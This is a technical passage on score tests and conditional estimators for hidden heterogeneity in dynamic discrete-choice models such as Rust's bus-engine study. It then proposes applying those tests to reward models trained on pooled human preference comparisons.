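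Rust also tested whether individual buses within a group had the same distribution of monthly mileage, and found p-values between 0.37 and 0.99. But he counted three free parameters per bus when there are only two, because the shares of months in the three mileage bands add up to one. With the correct count, the test still doesn't reject equal distributions at the 5% level in any of the four groups, though group 4 comes close (p ≈ 0.05). The same correction lowers the p-value for pooling groups 1 to 3 from 0.93 to about 0.02, which makes the case for pooling them much weaker.

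All of these are ordinary tests, because the analyst knows which bus belongs to which group. When types are hidden, the only evidence of a bus's type is its history. For example, two buses of the same make and year may differ permanently because one has a hillier route or a faulty cooling system.

### The score for a hidden type

Suppose one cost parameter, a, differs permanently between buses, with a small variance. For one bus, let y_t be 1 if Zurcher replaces the engine in month t and 0 otherwise, p_t the fitted probability of replacement, and e_t = y_t − p_t the residual. Let D_t and D′_t be the first and second derivatives of v_replace − v_keep with respect to a, at the bus's mileage in that month.

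Rust's likelihood for a bus is a product of choice probabilities and of probabilities for the monthly mileage. If a affects only costs, the mileage probabilities do not contain it. The first derivative of the log-likelihood is then Σ_t e_t D_t, and the second is Σ_t e_t D′_t − Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t)D_t². Chesher's argument, applied to the whole history of the bus, gives a contribution of

M_i = (Σ_t e_t D_t)² − Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t)D_t² + Σ_t e_t D′_t,

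and half the sum of M_i over buses is the score for the variance of a. The first two terms are the same as for an annotator who makes several choices, with D_t in place of the feature difference. The third is new. It is zero in a static logit, where utility is linear in the coefficients, but W is a curved function of a.

The type enters D_t twice, through the current payoff and through W. If a is the replacement cost, then

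D_t = −1 + δ(N_keep − N_replace),

where N is the expected discounted number of future replacements after each decision. Suppose the earliest time to replace an engine is ten years after its installation, the chance from then on is 20% a year, and the yearly discount factor is 0.9. For an engine that is due, the discounted number of future replacements is 0.856 after keeping it and 0.332 after replacing it. A bus whose replacement cost is higher by 1 therefore has log-odds of replacement that are lower by only 0.476, because keeping the engine mostly postpones the expense. For a brand-new engine in Rust's model the log-odds fall by the full 1, since both decisions lead to the same future. An analyst who used the static formula would give the wrong weights to old and new engines.

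The extra computation is modest. Rust notes that his method of solving for W also produces the first derivatives of W, and the second derivatives require solving one more set of linear equations, as they do for routes. To get bootstrap critical values, the analyst has to simulate each bus's whole history from its first recorded mileage, because a simulated replacement changes all later mileages.

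### The after-effects of a choice

Choices in this model affect later choices through the mileage, an effect economists call state dependence. The score test remains valid if the model describes this effect correctly. The residual for the current month then still averages zero given the bus's history, so products of residuals from different months also average zero. The test can be invalid if the model describes state dependence incorrectly.

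Suppose households repeatedly choose between two brands, A and B. In one town, half of the households buy A 80% of the time and the other half buy it 20% of the time, whatever they bought before. In another town, all households are alike, but each buys the same brand as last time with probability 68%. In both towns, 68% of consecutive purchases match and each brand has half the market. We can't tell the towns apart from data on two purchases per household, and a test that doesn't account for habit would give evidence of hidden types in both.

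A longer history can separate them. Take households that bought B first, and look at their next three purchases.

| Next three purchases | Lasting tastes | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | 5.1% | 14.8% |
| A, B, A | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Both sequences contain two purchases of A and end with A. If only lasting tastes affect choices, the order of purchases doesn't matter, so the two sequences are equally common. Habit makes the sequence with fewer switches more common.

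In the bus model, hidden types distort the estimated effect of engine age. Old engines disproportionately belong to buses that are expensive to re-engine, and Zurcher is slow to replace those engines at any age. In a pooled model, their survival makes age look less harmful than it is.

Rust added the previous month's decision to the model and used a score test to check for any remaining dependence on the past. If mileage captures everything that matters about the past, the coefficient on that decision should be zero.

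| Buses | Score statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 1–3 | 8.15 | 0.004 |
| Group 4 | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| All four pooled | 21.43 | <0.001 |

He suggests that permanent differences between buses may have caused the rejections, and that splitting the fleet into more uniform groups would help. The test did not reject for group 4, which fits that explanation. But the test would also reject if the unrecorded costs persisted, for example because the workshop stayed full for two months in a row.

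### The first observation

The second difficulty, called the initial-conditions problem, is that the data often begin after households have already started making choices. The first recorded state already reflects a household's type, so the mix of types differs between households with different starting states. In the town with lasting tastes, 80% of the households whose first recorded purchase was B belong to the half that prefers B.

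This problem mostly doesn't affect Rust's four groups, because their records begin when the buses were new. But the records for two older groups, bought in 1972, start only in December 1974.

The starting state may depend on hidden types, but this doesn't cause false alarms in the score test, because there are no types if the null hypothesis is true. It does affect the test's power and the interpretation of the result. Chesher's expansion loses its first-order term because the hidden deviation averages zero across all buses, but the average may not be zero among buses with the same starting mileage. The first-order term then remains and can carry more information than the variance, but the test ignores it. An analyst can use this information by checking whether the first recorded state still predicts later choices once the model includes the current state. If it does, the cause may be hidden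 types, or choices may depend on more of the past than the model allows.

### Tests built on moment conditions

The same first-order term causes problems in models without a full likelihood. Many economic models assume only that certain averages are zero, for example that the error in an equation is uncorrelated with a set of variables. These assumptions are called moment conditions and are written E[g(z, β)] = 0, where z is the data. Hahn and colleagues developed tests for neglected heterogeneity in these models.

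Suppose the conditions hold for each person at that person's own parameters, β + τw. Expanding around the mean β and taking averages gives

E[g(z, β)] ≈ −τ E[(∂g/∂β′)w] − ½τ² E[w′(∂²g/∂β∂β′)w],

where the last term stands for one such expression per condition. If the first derivatives of g are unrelated to w, the term in τ is zero. Hidden variation then pushes the sample moments away from zero in a direction given by the average second derivatives of g. The simple test measures how far the moments have moved in that direction. It requires more moment conditions than parameters, because estimation uses up as many conditions as there are parameters.

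The term in τ is zero when the first derivatives depend only on outside variables, as in a static panel model. In a dynamic panel, the explanatory variables include a person's earlier outcomes, which depend on that person's own parameter. For example, in the model y_t = βy_{t−1} + u_t, with errors of variance 1, half of the people might have β = 0.2 and the other half β = 0.8. The long-run variance of y is then 1.04 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. The people with the larger coefficient therefore get more weight in a pooled regression, which gives 0.64 although the mean coefficient is 0.5.

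The simple test can't detect differences in β here. The natural moment condition, that y_{t−1}(y_t − βy_{t−1}) averages zero, is linear in β, so its second derivative, which gives the test its direction, is zero. In nonlinear dynamic models the test does have a direction, but generally not the most powerful one, because the best direction depends on how w is related to the data, which the analyst doesn't know. This doesn't cause false alarms, since w plays no role when everyone is the same.

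Hahn and colleagues found a partial remedy in generalised empirical likelihood, which estimates β while reweighting the observations so that the moment conditions hold exactly in the sample. Its version of the information-matrix equality produces the second derivatives plus two terms containing covariances between the moments and their first derivatives. These two terms allow for some forms of dependence between w and the data. They vanish in static models of the kind described above and are absent from standard two-step estimation.

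### Comparing histories that cancel the type

Comparing purchase sequences also gives an estimator of the effect of past choices. Consider a logit where a household's log-odds of choosing A are a_i, which represents its type, plus b if its previous choice was A. After an initial B, the probability of (B, A, A) divided by that of (A, B, A) is exp(b) for every value of a_i. An analyst can therefore estimate b from the relative frequency of such sequences without assuming anything about how types are distributed or how they relate to the first purchase. Gary Chamberlain established this result in the 1980s for people who do not look ahead.

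Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, extended it to people who do. The log-probability of a history in their models has the form

U′g(type) + S′b,

where U and S are counts computed from the history. U is a sufficient statistic for the type, which means that among histories with the same U, the probabilities no longer depend on it. Maximising the likelihood within such sets gives the conditional estimate of b.

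Looking ahead makes no difference if only the last choice matters, because the value of the future then depends on the current choice alone and becomes part of the type's intercept. It makes a great difference for engines. The future value of keeping an engine depends on its age and on the type together, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that in general nothing about the effect of age can then be learned in this way. They get around this by assuming that costs stop rising at some age, which they estimate from the data. If that age is three years, for example, the analyst can compare two seven-year histories:

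- Keep for two years, replace, then keep for four years.
- Keep for three years, replace, then keep for three years.

The ratio of their probabilities depends only on how much the cost of keeping an engine rises between ages two and three. The method recovers that last increase and none of the earlier ones.

The conditional estimate is valid whether or not there are hidden types of this kind, but the ordinary pooled estimate, though more precise, is valid only if there are none. A large difference between the two is therefore evidence of hidden types. The analyst can test the difference with the statistic that Hausman and McFadden used to compare estimates with and without an option, and does not need to fit a mixture model.

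Aguirregabiria and colleagues simulated fleets of 1,000 buses in which the true age effect is 1 and only the replacement cost varies. The estimates below are averages over 1,000 samples of 14 periods. The last three columns show how often the comparison rejected the hypothesis that there are no types at the 5% level.

| Replacement costs | Pooled estimate | Conditional estimate | 7 periods | 14 periods | 14 periods, first 7 unobserved |
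|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 8, standard deviation 2 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 77.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Half 4.5, half 9 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 82.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half 8, half 9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 5.7% | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| All 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% |

The test easily detects hidden differences large enough to cut the pooled estimate of the age effect almost in half, but it usually misses small ones, which bias the estimate by about 4%. The initial-conditions problem was mild in these designs. A two-type mixture that ignored it gave an average estimate of 0.995 when there were two types, with costs of 4.5 and 9. When costs were normally distributed, the same mixture gave 0.90 with data from the start and 0.86 with the first seven periods unobserved.

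### Too few engines

Rust's own data contain much less information. Aguirregabiria and colleagues treated Zurcher's decisions as yearly and used an engine's age in place of its mileage. Of the 104 buses, 45 never had an engine replaced, 58 had one replacement and one had two. Histories without a replacement add no information to the conditional estimate, so only 59 buses were left.

The conditional estimate of the last cost increase was 1.70, with a standard error of 1.02. The pooled estimates were between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the cost function, with standard errors below 0.08. The test statistics ranged from 1.5 to 1.7, with p-values from 0.19 to 0.22, so the test didn't reject. With a standard error this large, 80% power would require a true difference of about 2.9, more than six times the largest pooled estimate. A two-type mixture gave no evidence of types either, since the search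 ended at a single type from each of thousands of starting values.

A score test would use all 104 buses, but it couldn't do much better on this question. Zurcher replaced the engine at most once in 103 of them, so there is almost no chance to see whether a bus that needed one early replacement would need another. With one replacement per bus, the test can separate bus types from the effect of age only by relying on the assumed curve.

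The conditional approach allows types to differ in how much they like an option, but assumes they all respond equally strongly to a state that depends on past choices. If maintenance costs rose faster for some buses than for others, neither estimate would be reliable.

Comparing the conditional and pooled estimates also relies on the logistic form. For binary choices with independent errors, Chamberlain proved that conditioning can identify the coefficients only if the errors are logistic. A different error distribution could make the two estimates diverge even in a uniform fleet. It could also cause a false positive in the score test, because heavier-tailed errors and a mixture of buses that are cheap and expensive to re-engine would both produce more replacements at low mileage and fewer at high mileage than the logit predicts. Bradley Larsen and co-authors tested the extreme value assumption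 for Rust's model in a 2012 paper. An analyst who finds signs of hidden types in a dynamic logit should run such a test before attributing the misfit to differences among the units.

### Reshuffling the markets

A third approach, from Bugni, Bunting and Ura's *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples* (2020), tests whether a set of markets all behave in the same way, without requiring a utility function or an error distribution. A market is any unit with a history of states and actions, and the method covers single decision makers as well as competing firms, so each bus could count as a market. The null hypothesis is that the probabilities of each action given the current state, and of each next state given the current state and action, are the same in every market and period.

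If that is true, many rearrangements of the data are exactly as probable as the data. Suppose two markets stay in the same state for five years, and one builds a plant every year while the other never does. The last year counts separately, because the data do not include the state that followed it. There are 70 ways to distribute four plants over the eight earlier market-years and two ways to place the last one, which makes 140 equally likely arrangements. Only two of them are as lopsided as the data, so the p-value is 2/140, or 1.4%.

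Real data have far too many arrangements to list, so the method samples them:

1. Pick two markets at random.
2. Reshuffle their states at random, keeping each market's first state and the pair's total number of moves from each state to each other state.
3. Reassign the actions at random in all markets, keeping the total number of times each action occurred between each pair of successive states, and the count of actions by state in the final period.
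4. Compute a statistic that measures how much the markets differ, and repeat from the new arrangement.

The p-value is the share of arrangements with a statistic at least as large as the one from the original data. Bugni and colleagues prove that, as the number of reshuffles grows, the false-alarm rate does not exceed the chosen level, for any number of markets and periods and any test statistic. Keeping the first states fixed also deals with the initial-conditions problem, since markets may start in different states under the null hypothesis.

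The guarantee for small samples matters because the panels in this literature are short. An earlier bootstrap test by Taisuke Otsu, Martin Pesendorfer and Yuya Takahashi relies on a large number of periods, but Bugni and colleagues list applications with four, five and 24. They apply their own test to data from Stephen Ryan's study of American cement producers, which pooled 23 regional markets observed for nine or ten periods. The bootstrap test rejects equal behaviour in these data, but the reshuffling test does not. The reshuffling result is more credible because, in simulations, that test controlled false alarms well in small samples and could detect fairly small differences. Still, 23 short histories may be too few to reveal any differences that exist.

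The test could reject because markets differ permanently, because behaviour changed over time, or because firms in different markets settled into different equilibria of the same game. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the next action. If two firms with the same recorded capacity act differently because one expanded last year and the other long ago, the test can reject even though all the markets follow the same rules.

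## Testing a reward model fitted to pooled human comparisons

Reward models have the same likelihood as a binary logit, so the tests applied to data on bus engines and car buyers should also work on human comparisons of chatbot answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward-model loss as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model. But nobody appears to have published an information-matrix test of a reward model, or any other score test for differences in coefficients between annotators.

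The closest published work uses the same mathematics for other purposes. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled probability of choosing one answer over another by

σ(Δ) + ½σ″(Δ)V,

where Δ is the average reward gap and V is the variance of that gap across people. This is Chesher's expansion for a single comparison. They use the second term to correct direct preference optimization and don't test whether V is zero. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to measure lasting disagreement by asking the same annotators a question twice, but they try this only on synthetic data. An analyst who wants to test a real reward model therefore has to assemble a procedure from the econometrics, and nobody knows yet how well it performs on such data.

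### From a network to a small logit

After training, the analyst can freeze every layer of the network except the last. The model is then a logit with one weight for each of the network's features, or 4,096 weights for a model like LLaMA 7B. Let d be the difference in these features between two answers. Suppose annotator i's weights differ from the average by w_i a, where a is a direction in the space of weights and w_i measures how far the annotator lies along it. The annotator's reward gap between the two answers then differs from the average gap by w_i g, where g = a′d. Choosing a direction therefore means choosing one number, g, to compute for each comparison. An analyst can also take g from outside the network, for example by using the difference in word count.

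The proposed test has eight steps:

1. Divide the annotators at random into a training group and a test group, and train the reward model on the training group's comparisons only.
2. Freeze the network and compute its reward gap z for each of the test group's comparisons.
3. Choose a few features g on which annotators might disagree, such as length, politeness or readiness to refuse a request.
4. Fit an ordinary logit, without any penalty, to the test group's choices. Its variables are z, the features g and a constant for the answer shown first. Let r be the reward gap according to this logit, leaving out the constant.
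5. Take every pair of variables j and k from r and g, including each variable with itself. Multiply the residuals e from different comparisons by the same annotator and compute m_jk = Σ_i Σ_{s≠t} e_s e_t g_sj g_tk, where g_sj is the value of variable j in comparison s.
6. Remove the part of these sums that differences in noise would explain.
7. Find critical values by simulating choices from the logit in step 4, refitting it and recomputing the statistic.
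8. Report the estimated variance of each coefficient together with the p-value.

Step 6 here only requires subtracting the statistic for the entry m_rr from the statistic for all entries, because small differences in noise amount to a varying coefficient on r and so correspond to that single entry. With three features besides r, there are ten entries and the test has nine degrees of freedom. Step 7 takes little computing because the network stays frozen and the logit has few coefficients.

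PRISM is a suitable public data set. It contains conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged chatbot answers, and it gives each person a stable identifier. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) split the data as step 1 requires, training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1,113 of these people and holding out another 278, who contributed 5,402 comparisons, or about 19 each.

The table shows the smallest difference in taste the test could detect in data of this size and other sizes. It assumes one feature whose gap has a standard deviation of 1, fairly even choices, and a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The last column is for an annotator one standard deviation above the mean, facing a gap of 1 that leaves the average annotator indifferent.

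| Annotators | Comparisons each | Detectable standard deviation of taste | How often this annotator picks the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,641 | 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 278 | 19 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 51% |

The top two rows have the same total number of comparisons. A developer who plans to run this test should collect more than two comparisons from each annotator.

### Why the analyst has to choose directions

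Letting all 4,096 weights vary would produce 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, variances and covariances to test. The covariance matrix for these 8.4 million terms would have about 35 trillion distinct elements, but Raj's PRISM data contain only 26,876 comparisons.

A single sum can cover all the directions at once:

Σ_i Σ_{s≠t} e_s e_t d_s′d_t.

This is the score, apart from a constant, for an alternative in which every weight varies independently with the same variance. It needs only the inner products of feature differences, so there is no need to form the large matrix. But the test is weak if annotators disagree about only one thing. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and people differ in only one of the 4,096 directions. The other directions then add only noise, and the expected Z is 64 times smaller than in a test of the right direction. The smallest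 detectable standard deviation is eight times larger, about 1.9 instead of 0.24 for the PRISM test group. The sum over all directions is worth computing as a check for large and diffuse disagreement, but testing should rely mainly on a few well-chosen features.

The analyst can take these features from earlier research on what annotators disagree about, or search for them in the training group's data. Searching in the test group would invalidate the p-value. Demographic features may not help much. Raj estimated how each PRISM participant used the rating scale and compared the estimates with age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only a link between gender and the baseline of people's ratings remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Differences in what people value could still follow demographic lines more closely than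 differences in how they use a scale.

### A score that is not zero

Developers rarely train a reward model to the peak of its likelihood. If they add a penalty of (λ/2)|η|² on the weights η, the best fit satisfies

Σ e d = λη,

whereas the tests assume that this sum is zero. Multiplying both sides by η gives Σ e z = λ|η|², which is positive, so favourites win more often than the model predicts. Stopping the training early usually has a similar effect. A network that has trained for too long makes the opposite mistake on new comparisons and is too confident in its favourites.

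Both mistakes cause false alarms. Suppose all annotators have a coefficient of 1 on some feature and every comparison has a gap of 1, but training has shrunk the coefficient to 0.8. The favourite wins 73.1% of the time and the model predicts 69.0%, so each residual averages +0.041 and the product of two residuals averages +0.0017. With 278 annotators and 19 comparisons each, this is enough to make a two-sided test reject about 40% of the time, even though the annotators are identical. With 10,000 annotators and 100 comparisons each, the expected Z would be about 55. An overconfident model has the same problem, because its residuals average below zero but the product of two of them still averages above zero.

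The unpenalised logit in step 4 solves this part of the problem because it sets the score for each of its own variables to zero. After that fit, other errors in the frozen network are mostly harmless if each annotator judged a random sample of the comparisons. The same is true of a wrong link function.

Those other errors matter again when annotators choose what they judge, as PRISM participants did by holding their own conversations with the chatbots. If a network's scores are wrong for answers about religion, they will be wrong for most of the comparisons made by someone who mainly talks about religion, and in the test those errors will look like an unusual taste. With 278 annotators and 19 comparisons each, an error of about five percentage points is enough for an 80% chance of a false rejection, if it favours the tested feature in all comparisons by some annotators and counts against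 it in all comparisons by others. With 10,000 annotators and 100 comparisons each, one percentage point is enough. Letting the coefficients in step 4 differ by topic should help.

For analysts who also want to use the one-choice moment, refitting a few coefficients isn't enough. They have to subtract the part of the moment that the scores of the other weights predict, as C(α) tests do. This removes the first-order effect of errors in the weights but leaves an effect proportional to their square, which is negligible only if the errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). A logit with five coefficients easily meets this condition, but a network with thousands of features fitted to a few tens of thousands of comparisons may not. Little existing theory covers such networks. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*,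 derive confidence intervals for rewards but assume the features are known in advance and their number stays fixed as the data grow.

The data are also split because the features are learned. A large network can partly memorise the choices it trained on, especially when each prompt appears in only one comparison. Its residuals on those choices are then too small and no longer behave like those of a logit with fixed features. Splitting by annotator is safer than splitting each annotator's comparisons. If someone always writes about cooking and prefers short recipes, a network trained on half of that person's choices may learn to favour short recipes, and a test on the other half would then not detect the person's taste.

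### Identifiers, rankings and careless answers

Some data sets, such as Anthropic's widely used HH data on helpfulness and harmlessness, contain pairs of chosen and rejected conversations but no annotator identifiers. An outside analyst can't compute the products in step 5 from them and can run only the one-choice test, which detects any error in the shape of the curve. The company that collected the comparisons will often still have the identifiers, so developers are better placed than outsiders to run the test that needs them.

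Developers sometimes ask annotators to rank several answers and then convert each ranking into pairs. This can make residuals correlated even when people's preferences don't differ. Suppose every annotator is indifferent between answers A, B and C and ranks them at random. A beats both B and C with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the two comparisons were independent, so the residuals of the pairs A–B and A–C have a correlation of 1/3. To avoid mistaking this correlation for a difference in preference, the analyst can leave out products of residuals from the same ranking, or treat each ranking as one choice among several options.

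Many recorded choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence from surveys that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If such annotators choose more or less at random, most of their behaviour should appear as noise in the test. Repeated questions can identify them beforehand. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repetition can't reveal annotators who consistently read the instructions differently, such as those who take "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. In the score test, that would appear as a difference in taste.

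### How large is the difference?

Commercial data sets can be so large that the test rejects for differences nobody would care about, as the last row of the power table suggests. An estimate of the variance tells the developer more than the p-value does. For one feature, with v = p(1 − p), a simple estimate is

Σ_i Σ_{s≠t} e_s e_t g_s g_t / Σ_i Σ_{s≠t} v_s v_t g_s² g_t².

The variance formula comes from the same expansion as the test, so it is accurate only for small differences in preference. In the earlier example, half of the annotators have a length coefficient of 0 and half have 2, so the true variance is 1. If the length gap is 1 in every comparison, the formula gives 0.79. Resampling whole annotators gives a confidence interval.

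A reward model fitted to pooled choices can match users' average reward well even when their tastes differ greatly. Shirali and colleagues relabelled the HH data with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. These types would be easy to tell apart from a few choices by each user. A reward model trained on their pooled, anonymous choices agreed with the average reward of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on pairs that all three types labelled the same way raised this to 93.9%.

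A developer whose model fails the test can also check whether the disagreement makes the model's rankings depend on how often different kinds of answers appear in the comparisons, by varying those frequencies and refitting the model. Shirali and colleagues did a version of this calculation for 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions, using estimated rewards for different political groups. For 20% of the questions, some change in the mix of comparisons altered the pooled ranking of the options.

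### What binary comparisons cannot identify

The test can show that annotators' coefficients vary, but developers often want to know which types of annotator exist and how common they are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that developers can't generally learn this from one binary comparison per person, even with an unlimited number of people. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each person's reward is β′ψ, where ψ is a known list of features and β varies across people.

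The proof takes one line. Let half of the people have coefficients β and the other half −β. The share choosing the first answer is

½σ(β′d) + ½σ(−β′d) = ½,

because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The share is one half for every possible comparison and every β, so even unlimited data can't show which β is right.

The same identity applies to populations less symmetrical than this extreme example. If a population contains two equal groups with opposite coefficients, replacing both with the same total number of random clickers never changes a choice share. This is why the three different populations in the earlier example about repeated choices picked the longer answer equally often at every gap.

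Shirali and colleagues prove a related result, that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance V from anonymous comparisons. (An M-estimator minimises an average loss over the data points, as most learning methods do.) This is compatible with White's test, which sometimes detects varying coefficients from one choice per person, because a rejection doesn't show how much of the misfit comes from opposed preferences, weak preferences or random clicks, and those possibilities imply different variances.

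Saravanan and colleagues drop the assumed curve and consider each question separately. If annotators split evenly on a question, they may all be guessing, they may form two camps with firm opposite views, or they may have no preference and choose only because the interface forces them to. For any two such explanations that predict the same shares, every test based on anonymous binary choices is wrong at least half the time under one of them. Anything the one-choice test detects therefore depends on the assumed curve.

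### What repeated choices and third options add

Asking the same annotators each question twice helps separate lasting differences in preference from guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the covariance between an annotator's two answers to a question equals the variance of lasting preferences across annotators, provided that the answers are independent given those preferences. An equivalent measure is how much more often two annotators disagree with each other than one annotator changes their answer. Finding out how many annotators have no preference requires an interface that lets them say so.

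Measuring this for each question separately takes a lot of data. In one of their simulations, the level of lasting disagreement was 0.13 away from the threshold that separates "denoise" from "personalise". At that distance, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers to guarantee the right decision on a single question with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, but the score test will still usually need far less data per question because it combines evidence from many questions that share a feature. However, the score test depends on the fitted reward. A sensible compromise is to repeat a small random sample of questions and check that the two methods agree.

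Repetition isn't the only remedy. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and co-authors, which shows that one choice per person can identify the whole distribution of coefficients if each person chooses among at least three options. The theorem requires the following:

- The distribution's moments don't grow too fast, which holds for the normal and most other common distributions.
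- The features can vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's coefficients are unrelated to the options they see.

A short calculation shows why a third option helps. Suppose one option has utility u and the others have utility zero. For small u, the option's share is approximately

½ + u/4 with one rival, and ⅓ + (2/9)u + (1/27)u² with two.

Averaging over people replaces u² with its mean, which depends on how much tastes vary. The variance affects the average when there are two rivals but not when there is one, because with one rival the squared term and all other even powers are missing.

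The theorem assumes unlimited data and known features. In practice, the features that a network computes from real text don't vary freely in 4,096 directions. Chidambaram and colleagues tested an easier case with three simulated personalities. P1 and P2 had exactly opposite coefficients and each made up 30% of the simulated people, while P3 made up the other 40%. Each person made one choice. The figures show how often the best model for each personality predicted its preferences.

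| Training method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Several models, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Several models, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helps the opposed personalities, but they remain 18 to 19 points short of what the model could achieve if their types were known. Binary comparisons cannot distinguish this population from one in which everyone has the third personality and clicks at random 60% of the time. White's one-choice test could reject the single logit for both populations, but it would not indicate that opposed groups exist.

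If each person makes many binary comparisons, the analyst can in principle solve for that person's coefficients. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works if the feature differences span every direction and the person's choice probabilities are known. This requires at least as many comparisons per person as there are features, and a single observed choice gives much less information than a probability. Nineteen comparisons per person are far too few for 4,096 features. The score test can still detect variation in preferences from such data because it estimates one variance for the whole population rather than each person's coefficients.

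### Models that build the differences in

Since 2025, several groups have modelled differences between annotators directly, without testing for them first. How much work a test would save depends on how much work the larger model takes to fit, and on whether the test can detect the kind of difference that model represents.

Testing first would save the most computation with EM-DPO, the method Chidambaram and colleagues used for the middle rows of the table. It applies expectation–maximisation to several copies of a language model and retrains all of them in every round, while a test takes almost no computation by comparison. But a rejection wouldn't guarantee that the extra models are worthwhile. Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan using opinion polls from those countries, with 32 questions per person. The best EM-DPO model for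 each country was right 73.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everybody, though the best models had more pronounced preferences.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model using a mixed logit in which only the strength of preference varies. It multiplies the reward gap by a random positive number drawn from a log-normal or gamma distribution, so everyone prefers the same answer but some prefer it more strongly. In this report's terms, these are differences in noise, which step 6 deliberately removes. Testing for them first would save little, because the model adds only two parameters and can reduce to a fixed strength on its own. A test for opposed preferences, which MixDPO leaves out, would be more useful, because opposed preferences and varying strength can produce the same choice shares. MixDPO could therefore estimate varying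 strength when a quarter of the people prefer the opposite answer. Imai and colleagues treat the HH data as a relatively homogeneous control because it lacks subgroup labels, but missing labels are not evidence that the annotators agreed.

Raj's method corrects for the way people use a rating scale. It fits a line for each rater that converts the shared model's reward into that rater's score from 0 to 100, then pulls the lines towards the average. The pull is weaker when raters differ more and when the rater has supplied more data. On PRISM this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.52 to 23.33 points, or 8.6%. Testing for differences between raters first would add nothing, because the method already estimates the variance across raters and pools them completely if the estimate is zero. But the method doesn't address differences in taste, because a line with a positive slope preserves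 the order of the answers. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the correction. Most of the gain came from correcting for raters' different baselines, which cancel out when a rater compares two answers.

Liu, Lu and Sun multiply the reward gap by a scale that depends on recorded characteristics x of the annotator or the situation. The likelihood is harder to maximise than a logit's because it can have several peaks. A score test would be easy here. If the scale is 1 + γ′x, the slope of the log-likelihood at γ = 0 is Σ e z x, where e is the residual and z is the reward gap, so the analyst only has to test whether the residuals are related to the reward gap times each characteristic. The test would also be powerful. Because the characteristics are recorded, it is an ordinary test of a coefficient, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times the data, compared with 16 times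 when the differences are unrecorded. Failing to reject would justify keeping the simpler model with respect to these characteristics, but people could still differ in unrecorded ways or weigh the features differently.

Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, let all coefficients vary and make no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Their algorithm represents the distribution by a finite number of points and alternates between moving the points and adjusting their weights. They prove that it approaches the best possible fit if there are enough points, even though the likelihood can have several peaks as the points move. The average squared error of the estimated choice shares falls roughly as 1/n when the number of features is fixed. If a single logit fits well, the score test could make this computation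 unnecessary, but it would miss populations whose variation has little effect on the moments tested. The mixture model draws new coefficients for each observation, so it doesn't use the fact that one person made several choices, and good estimates of the shares don't identify which of several populations produced them.

A different approach is to let one model adapt to each new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a transformer that takes some of a person's past comparisons as input and predicts the next one. They prove that a simple version with a single linear-attention layer can remain wrong for some people even with unlimited comparisons. The layer summarises a person's choices by the average of choice times feature difference. This average is a nonlinear function of the person's coefficients, and the layer then applies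 a linear map, which can't fully invert it. An ordinary logistic regression on one person's comparisons does recover the coefficients if the comparisons are numerous and varied enough, so Sun, Xu and Wei go too far in describing the failure as a fundamental limit of binary labels. The score test uses a similar summary for each annotator, with residuals in place of choices. It doesn't need to recover the coefficients, because it only checks whether the summaries vary more than they would if everyone had the same preferences.

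Sun and colleagues overcome the failure by adding response times, which help indicate how strongly a person prefers the chosen answer. Response times might also improve the test. Someone who clicks carelessly and someone who finds two answers equally good both choose almost at random, but the careless annotator will probably be faster. If developers recorded response times along with annotator identifiers, an analyst would have some evidence about noise without relying on the fitted reward.
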